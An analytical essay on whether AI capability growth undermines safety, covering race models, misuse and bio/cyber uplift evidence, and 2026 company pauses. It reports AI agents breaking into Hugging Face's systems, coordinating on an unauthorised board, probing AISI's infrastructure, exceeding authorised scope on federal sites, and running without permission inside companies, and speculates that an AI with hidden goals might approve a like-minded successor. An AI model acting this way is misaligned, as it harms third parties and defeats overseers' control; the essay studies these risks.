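Soon after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman was optimistic about safety in an interview with Connie Loizos, which a forum user published as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He thought progress on capabilities had let OpenAI make its systems safer, and that safety work had, surprisingly, also helped capabilities.

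A commenter on the forum agreed that a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car, or to start a war because it has misunderstood the strategic situation. But the commenter worried more about AI systems that try to cause harm, and argued that these have to be safe by the time they are capable of it. The weak systems of the day were never going to kill anybody on purpose, so making them smarter sooner did not prevent such deaths. Faster progress would help only if AI had already passed its most dangerous level and was becoming safer, which the commenter found implausible.

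Suppose a future model is wise enough to refuse to harm people. Developing it sooner makes the world safer only if the models before it are less wise and can do serious harm. If those earlier models are too weak to do serious harm, people can wait for the wise model at little risk from AI itself.

The same commenter still thought it would be a bad idea for safety researchers to avoid every project that might raise capability, because they would give up realistic ways to make AI safer in return for small delays. Problems that make an AI system unsafe, such as unreliability and false statements, also make it less useful, so nearly any solution to them has some commercial value.

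The argument has a simple form. If a project adds $S$ units of safety and speeds up AI by $C$ units, and each unit of speed does as much harm as $X$ units of safety do good, its value is

$$S - X \times C$$

The commenter preferred a project that adds ten units of safety and one of capability to a project that adds one unit of safety and no capability. On this formula, that is right unless $X$ is above 9. A researcher who refused to advance capabilities at all would choose the project that adds no capability, whatever the value of $X$.

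The commenter estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding the same number of people to ordinary capabilities research might speed it up by about 3%, since the field is already crowded and depends on computing power. These are rough guesses, but anyone who favours strict avoidance needs a reason to think they are much too low.

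Another participant pointed to an alignment team at OpenAI that had used human feedback to make a language model follow instructions. The participant said this work was instrumental in bringing about ChatGPT much earlier than would otherwise have happened. ChatGPT then drew Google into closer competition and attracted billions in investment. The first commenter blamed the launch rather than the research. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without attracting attention, so a company can improve safety with human feedback without starting a race.

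Both explanations can be partly true, since OpenAI couldn't have launched the product without the method. But they lead to different advice. If the launch caused most of the harm, companies should be more careful about what they release, and safety researchers can continue their work. If a useful method almost always becomes a product, the researchers share responsibility for the product. Commercial pressure makes a company likely to turn a method into a product, while a university that studies small models is less likely to do so.

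The defender of strict avoidance also argued that improving the balance between safety and capability may be the right goal, but that people who use it as their rule will be tempted to overrate the safety value of whatever brings them money and prestige. Researchers who have to show that general test scores did not rise have less room to deceive themselves. This requirement works well for anomaly detection, where researchers can check accuracy on ImageNet. It is harder to apply to methods for supervising AI systems, which may be valuable only if they also make those systems more useful.

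A related forum debate was about whether small advances compound. If capability doubles every year and a safety project makes models 5% better, the gap in ability between the worlds with and without the project keeps growing, but every later milestone arrives only about 26 days sooner. Twenty such projects would bring each milestone forward by about 17 months if nobody else would have found the same improvements. The critics of externalities are therefore right that many small contributions add up, but wrong to suggest that a single early one brings later milestones forward by an ever-increasing amount.

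*Request stop advancing AI capabilities* takes a position in between. It asks people to stop pushing the capabilities frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose", but accepts that plenty of alignment research may be entangled with capabilities. That seems a sensible line for most researchers. It would allow human feedback but rule out building a stronger model in order to have something better to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject that plan, because other people will build such models anyway and safety researchers already have many neglected problems to work on.

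### AI systems that do alignment research

The most ambitious hope is that capable AI will work out how to make AI safe. In 2026 Anthropic's automated researchers, AI systems that carry out alignment research, mitigated ten alignment failures chosen as targets. Weaker models could not have done this work, so it is a direct benefit of capability. But someone had already identified these failures, and people most fear the ones that nobody has noticed.

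Work on known problems is also easier to automate, since a researcher can check whether the unwanted behaviour has become rarer. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum post on whether to speed up the abilities that alignment work needs, says current AI systems are bad at this work partly because of two other weaknesses: they reason poorly where no correct answer is available to check against, and they are bad at philosophy. If general AI research depends less on these skills, AI will speed up building new systems before it speeds up making them safe.

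Training AI systems to reason better about such questions might close the gap. But the same post gives the objection that whatever holds back alignment research also holds back capabilities research. A model that could judge unproven ideas about alignment would probably also be better at judging unproven ideas for building more powerful models, so this training may also speed up capabilities research considerably.

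*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats automated alignment research as very important because human researchers in the field are too few and too slow. It adds that even if AI systems did all the alignment work, the time available would still matter. Suppose making the next generation of AI safe takes four years of work at today's speed, and developers will build that generation in two years. Safety researchers would finish half the work. Now suppose AI makes safety research five times as fast but also lets developers build the next generation in six months. Researchers would complete two and a half of the four years' work, more than before but still not enough. If developers waited just under ten months instead of six, the researchers could finish.

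In this example, automation shortens the slowdown needed from two years to less than four months. A slowdown is still necessary unless AI speeds up safety research much more than it speeds up everything else.

People also have to decide whether to believe the results. Suppose checking took up a fifth of the effort in alignment research before automation. If AI does the other four-fifths ten times as fast and people check as carefully as before, the whole process goes only about 3.6 times as fast:

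$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

Letting AI do the checking too could speed up the work. That is reasonable for a result that anyone can reproduce with a simple test. It is much riskier for a claim that the next model can be trusted, because an AI with hidden goals might have a reason to approve a successor that shares them.

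## How capability enlarges the harm from misuse and accidents

Even an AI system with no goals of its own can help someone who wants to kill. Rising capability can enlarge harm by enabling more people to cause a catastrophe and by making each failure of a powerful system more damaging.

### More people who could cause a catastrophe

Suppose that $n$ people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them does so with probability $p$ in any given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

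$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person capable of causing a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the annual risk of at least one catastrophe is 0.1% with 1,000 such people, 9.5% with 100,000, and 63% with a million. A million people would cause one catastrophe a year on average, but the risk is below 100% because some years would have several and others none.

Nobody has measured $p$. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That is a guess about how many people are willing, and not all of them would try in any one year, or succeed, so $p$ could be much lower.

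The independence assumption is also doubtful. One successful attack might inspire imitators, or lead governments to impose controls that stop the next one. Uncertainty about whether the weapon works matters too, because it affects everyone's chances at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the weapon works for nobody, and a 50% chance that $p$ is two in a million. The average is still one in a million, and 1,000 people still create a risk of about 0.1%, but a million people create a risk of 43% instead of 63%. Over ten years, the formula would put the risk from a million people at almost 100%, but here it can never exceed 50%.

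Increasing the number of capable people raises the risk only if $p$ doesn't fall enough to compensate. If better defences cut $p$ to one in 100 million, a million capable people would create a risk of about 1% a year, far less than the risk from 100,000 people at the old rate.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

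Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and at least a few people want to destroy civilisation. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis is weaker than a claim about existential catastrophe.

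Weapons that are easy to make are only one kind of black ball. A technology might instead give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first, or lead millions of people to each do something slightly harmful, as with greenhouse gas emissions. An experiment might also go wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

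He doubts that making people less destructive would help much. Halving the number of willing attackers might cut the danger from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Given that range, halving the number prevents catastrophe only in the few cases where there were barely enough attackers to cause it. He also thinks that developing protective technologies first would gain time but can't solve the problem if destruction keeps a permanent advantage over protection.

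That leaves much stronger global government and policing that can stop nearly every attack while it is still being prepared. Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software scans for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, grants that some possible technologies are what Bostrom calls black balls, but disagrees with his response to them. When a commenter said this was not really a disagreement with Bostrom, the author replied that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance if such technologies exist. Bostrom's wording is more guarded. He describes what civilisation would need in order to have a general ability to deal with easily made weapons, and he leaves others to weigh the arguments against surveillance.

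Those arguments are serious. A government that could stop every conspiracy could also stop every attempt to remove it, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship might itself be an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, since no period of safety, however long, would show that the urn contains no black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true. The hypothesis explains how one dangerous discovery could outweigh many beneficial ones, but it does not establish whether AI would produce dangerous discoveries faster than protective ones.

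### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

In the 2024 paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

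Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly fail at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

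If all four are true, people shouldn't make AI safer.

The first premise holds if the yearly chance of failure stays above some fixed level, but not if it falls fast enough. If the chance is 20% this year and safety work halves it every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 35%. The three philosophers answer that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, which they think unlikely because fallible people have to write and enforce the safeguards, and because near-perfect safety takes fine control, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, while destruction takes very little. They add that even if AI strengthened safety and destruction equally, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't make failure certain, so safety work may still prevent the disaster altogether.

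The argument also compares only the first failures. The paper itself describes a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. Letting the small disaster happen makes sense only if it would help prevent the larger ones. The paper says this is possible with AI, since an early failure might lead people to take more care.

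If that is right, a simple count of lives supports their argument. A disaster that kills 10,000 people would be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of losing all eight billion by slightly more than one in a million. But the same count favors safety work if that work lowers the chance by the same tiny amount. The dispute is therefore about whether safety work makes the final disaster more or less likely, and comparing the sizes of first failures can't settle that.

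The authors also concede that if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, their argument applies only until AI becomes powerful enough to reach it. Similarly, chalk can't make a fall worse for a climber who is already high enough to die from one. They doubt that there is such a limit, since AI could do worse than kill everyone. They also accept measures that make failures less harmful as well as less likely, such as handles fixed to the rock that the climber could grab as she fell.

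### What agents did without permission in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the attack as an attempt to obtain a benchmark solution, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. In either case, no malicious person was directing them.

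The attack also shows why the formula for many actors is a poor guide to AI agents. Unlike a thousand people with different characters and upbringings, a thousand copies of one model share its flaws and can all go wrong in the same situation. More capable agents can then do more damage because they coordinate better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also had incidents. In one case, according to The Decoder, a model whose task was impossible because of a setup mistake ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI said it might have worked against a less secure system. AISI also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's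 Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. In simulations, AISI has seen OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursue such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

Although these failures were far smaller than the ones in the climbing argument, OpenAI still paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. People can therefore learn from early failures without deliberately leaving systems unsafe. But the incidents also support part of the argument, because perfect containment in July would have prevented a useful warning.

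METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a more serious failure, in which agents inside an AI company run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small operation like this but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected such operations to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could have withdrawn silently or removed details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

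### Whether defence keeps up

People can use the same capability for attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns software vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. Suppose a system contains $N$ vulnerabilities, the attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$. If each side's discoveries are random and neither exceeds $N$, the number that only the attacker knows about is on average

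$$A \times \left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

The table applies this to a system with 100 vulnerabilities. In the last column, the defender repairs only 60% of those it finds.

| Found by each side | Left to the attacker if the defender repairs everything it finds | Left to the attacker if it repairs 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 90 | 9 | 41.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same vulnerabilities. As tools keep improving, the defender finds nearly all the vulnerabilities, leaving few for the attacker to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasion, where small armies leave gaps in the front and large ones fill them. Their software model assumes that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities, so for defenders to gain this later advantage in practice, they have to find old vulnerabilities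 faster than programmers create new ones. If automated tools lead both sides to the same vulnerabilities, defenders do better than the model implies.

In the last column, 40% of the vulnerabilities stay unrepaired, so the defender never gains much from better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar problem about organisations that lag behind in security. Defence has the long-run advantage only if companies invest in it, and many may not. A large bank might repair a vulnerability within hours, while a small hospital might need months.

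Defenders don't always benefit in the end when both they and attackers invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that are together sufficient for defenders to benefit. First, fully protecting a point must defeat an attack there. Second, defenders must eventually be able to protect every point. Third, attackers must be able to exploit gaps at lower levels of investment. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at any point and fail otherwise. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, two missiles get through in an attack of ten and twenty get through in an attack of a hundred, even though both sides have grown equally.

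#### The evidence on cyberattacks

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

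A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed those six every time, so they can't measure how much further its ability extends.

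AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results show that AI can attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but not that it can beat a well-defended one. Some evidence about stronger targets comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

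AISI reports that defenders have also made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and its own engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their research platform. This evidence is less precise than the attack results, partly because successful attacks are easy to count and nobody can observe the break-ins that a repair prevented. So the lack of comparable figures is only weak evidence that defenders have gained less.

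Defenders also benefit if they get a new model first. In 2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose that defenders use those months to find and repair 90 of a system's 100 vulnerabilities, while attackers with older tools find ten. On average, one of the attackers' ten would still be open, compared with nine if defenders had also found and repaired only ten. But the lead is getting shorter, since AISI had measured it at six to ten months in 2025. It also protects only those who use it, so a capability gain could make banks safer and small hospitals less safe.

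#### The evidence on biological weapons

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, but these may be harder to defend against than attacks on software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. However, some protections, such as cleaner indoor air, work against many diseases, and governments can put them in place before they know which pathogen to expect.

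The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the usual safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

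So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers therefore also pooled the results from all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

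Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Many people had expected the main obstacle to be practical skill, since a written answer can't teach dexterity. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice partly explains the weak effect, newer models might help beginners more, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with them.

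Newer evidence comes mostly from computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. This effect is much larger than the one seen in the laboratory, but the tasks involved analysing data rather than growing a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's test of whether its model helped beginners plan a biological attack better than a rival model did. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, so the test is a weak basis for ruling out such help. Reflection also did no laboratory work to check the plans.

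Trained people may gain more than beginners. Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies use such thresholds to decide when to add protection, not to measure the probability of an attack. In the formula, help for experts mainly raises $p$ for a fairly small group, while help for beginners could raise $n$ enormously.

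Developers can make this help harder to get. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, though people might undo it with further training. Attackers also need physical materials, which software can't supply. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine for it. That would lower $p$ even for people with excellent AI advice, without surveillance of the whole population.

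## How competition turns capability gains into less caution

Developers can make misuse and accidents less likely by filtering training data, testing a model for longer or keeping it off the market. These precautions take time and money, and a company that takes them may lose customers to one that doesn't. As models become more capable, developers have more harm to prevent but also more to gain from being first, so their safety efforts may not increase with capability.

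### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

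A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

For example, two fully hostile teams ($e=1$) might know that A's capability is 0.8 and B's is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a one-in-five chance of success to letting A win. So A has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where B could match A's score only by dropping every precaution and would gain nothing by undercutting it. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

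More generally, if A leads by $\Delta$, B has to accept a safety level of $s_A - \Delta$ to draw level, while losing is worth $(1-e)s_A$ to it. B is indifferent between the two when

$$s_A = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If $e$ were 0.5, A could afford a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

The leader's caution therefore depends on the size of its lead, not on either team's absolute capability. If both teams improve by 0.1, the lead and the chance of disaster stay the same. If only B improves, from 0.5 to 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If only A improves, to 0.9, the chance falls to 60%. So in this model, capability gains weaken caution and make disaster more likely only when they help a follower catch up.

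#### Rivals, enmity and information

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster, averaged over the capabilities that teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
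| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a $\mu$ of 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

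The oddest result is that, in every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that information can't tell whether cutting corners would decide who wins, while a team that knows a rival is just behind can tell that it would.

The last two rows show that risk falls when capability matters more than skipping precautions. $\mu$ measures how far the teams' abilities differ compared with what they could gain by giving up safety, not how advanced AI is. If skipping every precaution would save a week and the leader is a year ahead, the leader has no reason to skip any. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches where recklessness brings little advantage.

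Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, calculates each team's expected value. When the two hostile teams in the first row know each other's capabilities, each can expect one sixth, compared with one half if both took full precautions. Both would therefore benefit from an agreement, although each would also have a reason to break it.

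People do seem to behave somewhat like this in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Risk appetite alone couldn't explain this. But the participants weren't risking death, and they had no board, regulator or employees who might resign.

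### When a safety advance buys speed

The race model treats safety as something a team can simply choose. In practice developers have to produce it, and it may get more expensive as AI improves. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has each company divide its resources between safety and performance. In simplified form, safety is

$$s = A\,X_s^{\,\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_s$ is what the company spends on safety, $p$ is performance, and $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how productive the spending is. The exponent $\theta$ is the "safety tax". If $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are both 0.5 (numbers picked for illustration), a company that doubles its performance has to double its safety spending just to stay as safe as before. If it spends the same as before, safety falls by about 29%.

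Suppose that researchers find a method that doubles $A$. The company could keep its model as it is and be twice as safe, or make the model up to four times as capable and be no less safe than before. Robert Trager and his co-authors have modelled this kind of trade-off, including cases where developers use a safety advance to increase performance. Drivers do something similar if they go faster because they have better brakes. Competition pushes towards the second choice, since a company that keeps the whole advance as safety may lose to one that doesn't. If a more capable model also does more damage when it fails, the world can end up worse off even though the probability of failure is the same.

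How much of this happens depends on $\theta$, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. It can be close to zero or even negative. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that kept crashing, so its maker has to improve speed and safety together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats lowering the tax as a research goal. For example, an agent that explains its reasoning in readable form may be slower than one that doesn't, so researchers would try to speed it up until developers lose little by choosing it. The paper also recommends measuring the trade-off on realistic tasks. Lowering the tax seems to me the most useful response to the race model that a safety researcher can make alone, because it lets developers be more cautious without having to be more altruistic.

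### Racing on pace

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast three companies develop AI. Each decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable, while safety spending stays fixed. Each has two selfish reasons to hurry. Moving faster improves its chance of winning the market, and it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would ruin all three companies and each counts only its own loss.

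In the baseline, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. If the companies all followed a rule that served their joint interests, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If they kept racing but were each required to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, instead of the baseline 5%, the chance would be 53.6%.

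These figures can't show that companies are racing, because the model assumes it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the companies' sensitivity to the contest at whatever value made them race that fast. The comparison between the two motives is more interesting. Removing the contest for the market first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These shares depend on which motive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. So making companies pay for the danger they create, for instance through liability, would help but probably leave a good deal of racing in place.

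Gan also finds that if every company published its capability research at once, racing would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, since nobody could get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, close rivals are the most reckless, because Armstrong's teams can still get ahead by cutting corners when their abilities are equal, whereas Gan's companies would have the same capabilities whatever they did. Real companies that published their methods could still train bigger models or skip tests, and Gan concedes that foreign rivals would also read the papers.

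### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence of weakening caution in 2026 is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old version set out the protections each level of capability would require. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

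The new version dropped the promise and turned some protections, including a very demanding standard of computer security, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that certain commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

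Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is roughly what the race model's formula $s_A = \Delta/e$ predicts.

Still, the change was smaller than it sounds. According to GovAI, Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving an insider's personal view, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. So Anthropic's caution had depended on its rivals from the start, and in 2026 the company acted on that condition.

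OpenAI has a similar condition. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any adjustment and first check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This clause is weaker evidence that competition reduces caution than an actual relaxation of the rules would be. But if several companies have clauses like this, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their rules.

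*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It focuses mainly on a race between the United States and China. Such a race would probably leave less time and money for alignment work and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

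### The pauses from July to September

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed its own research, which a simple story about racing wouldn't predict. It stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

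OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS contrasted this with Meta's behaviour in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused again after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, for example by reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the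 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests.

In these decisions, greater capability made companies more cautious. The agents of 2023 couldn't have broken into anything, so their makers had nothing to fear from them. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each team makes one choice and learns nothing before the end, while real companies get warnings and change their minds. A warning also gives a company selfish reasons to slow down, because another incident like the Hugging Face one could bring lawsuits, regulators and lost customers for the company that caused it.

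Yet the model allows for some caution, because a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win. A two-week pause by a company that is months ahead is consistent with that. In the August pause, a safety advance may also have allowed higher performance. OpenAI held back its largest run while it tested its safeguards, then restarted it on 28 August. Whether the company ended up safer overall depends on how much more dangerous the resulting AI system was, and outsiders can't tell.

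### The pledges and what came of them

Amodei's September essay, which argues for one or two extra years, links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what others did, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei reports in the second essay that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

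Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate. The evaluator pledge is a fair example of competition spreading a good practice, but it is also easy to copy, because having an evaluator in its office doesn't stop a company from training a model.

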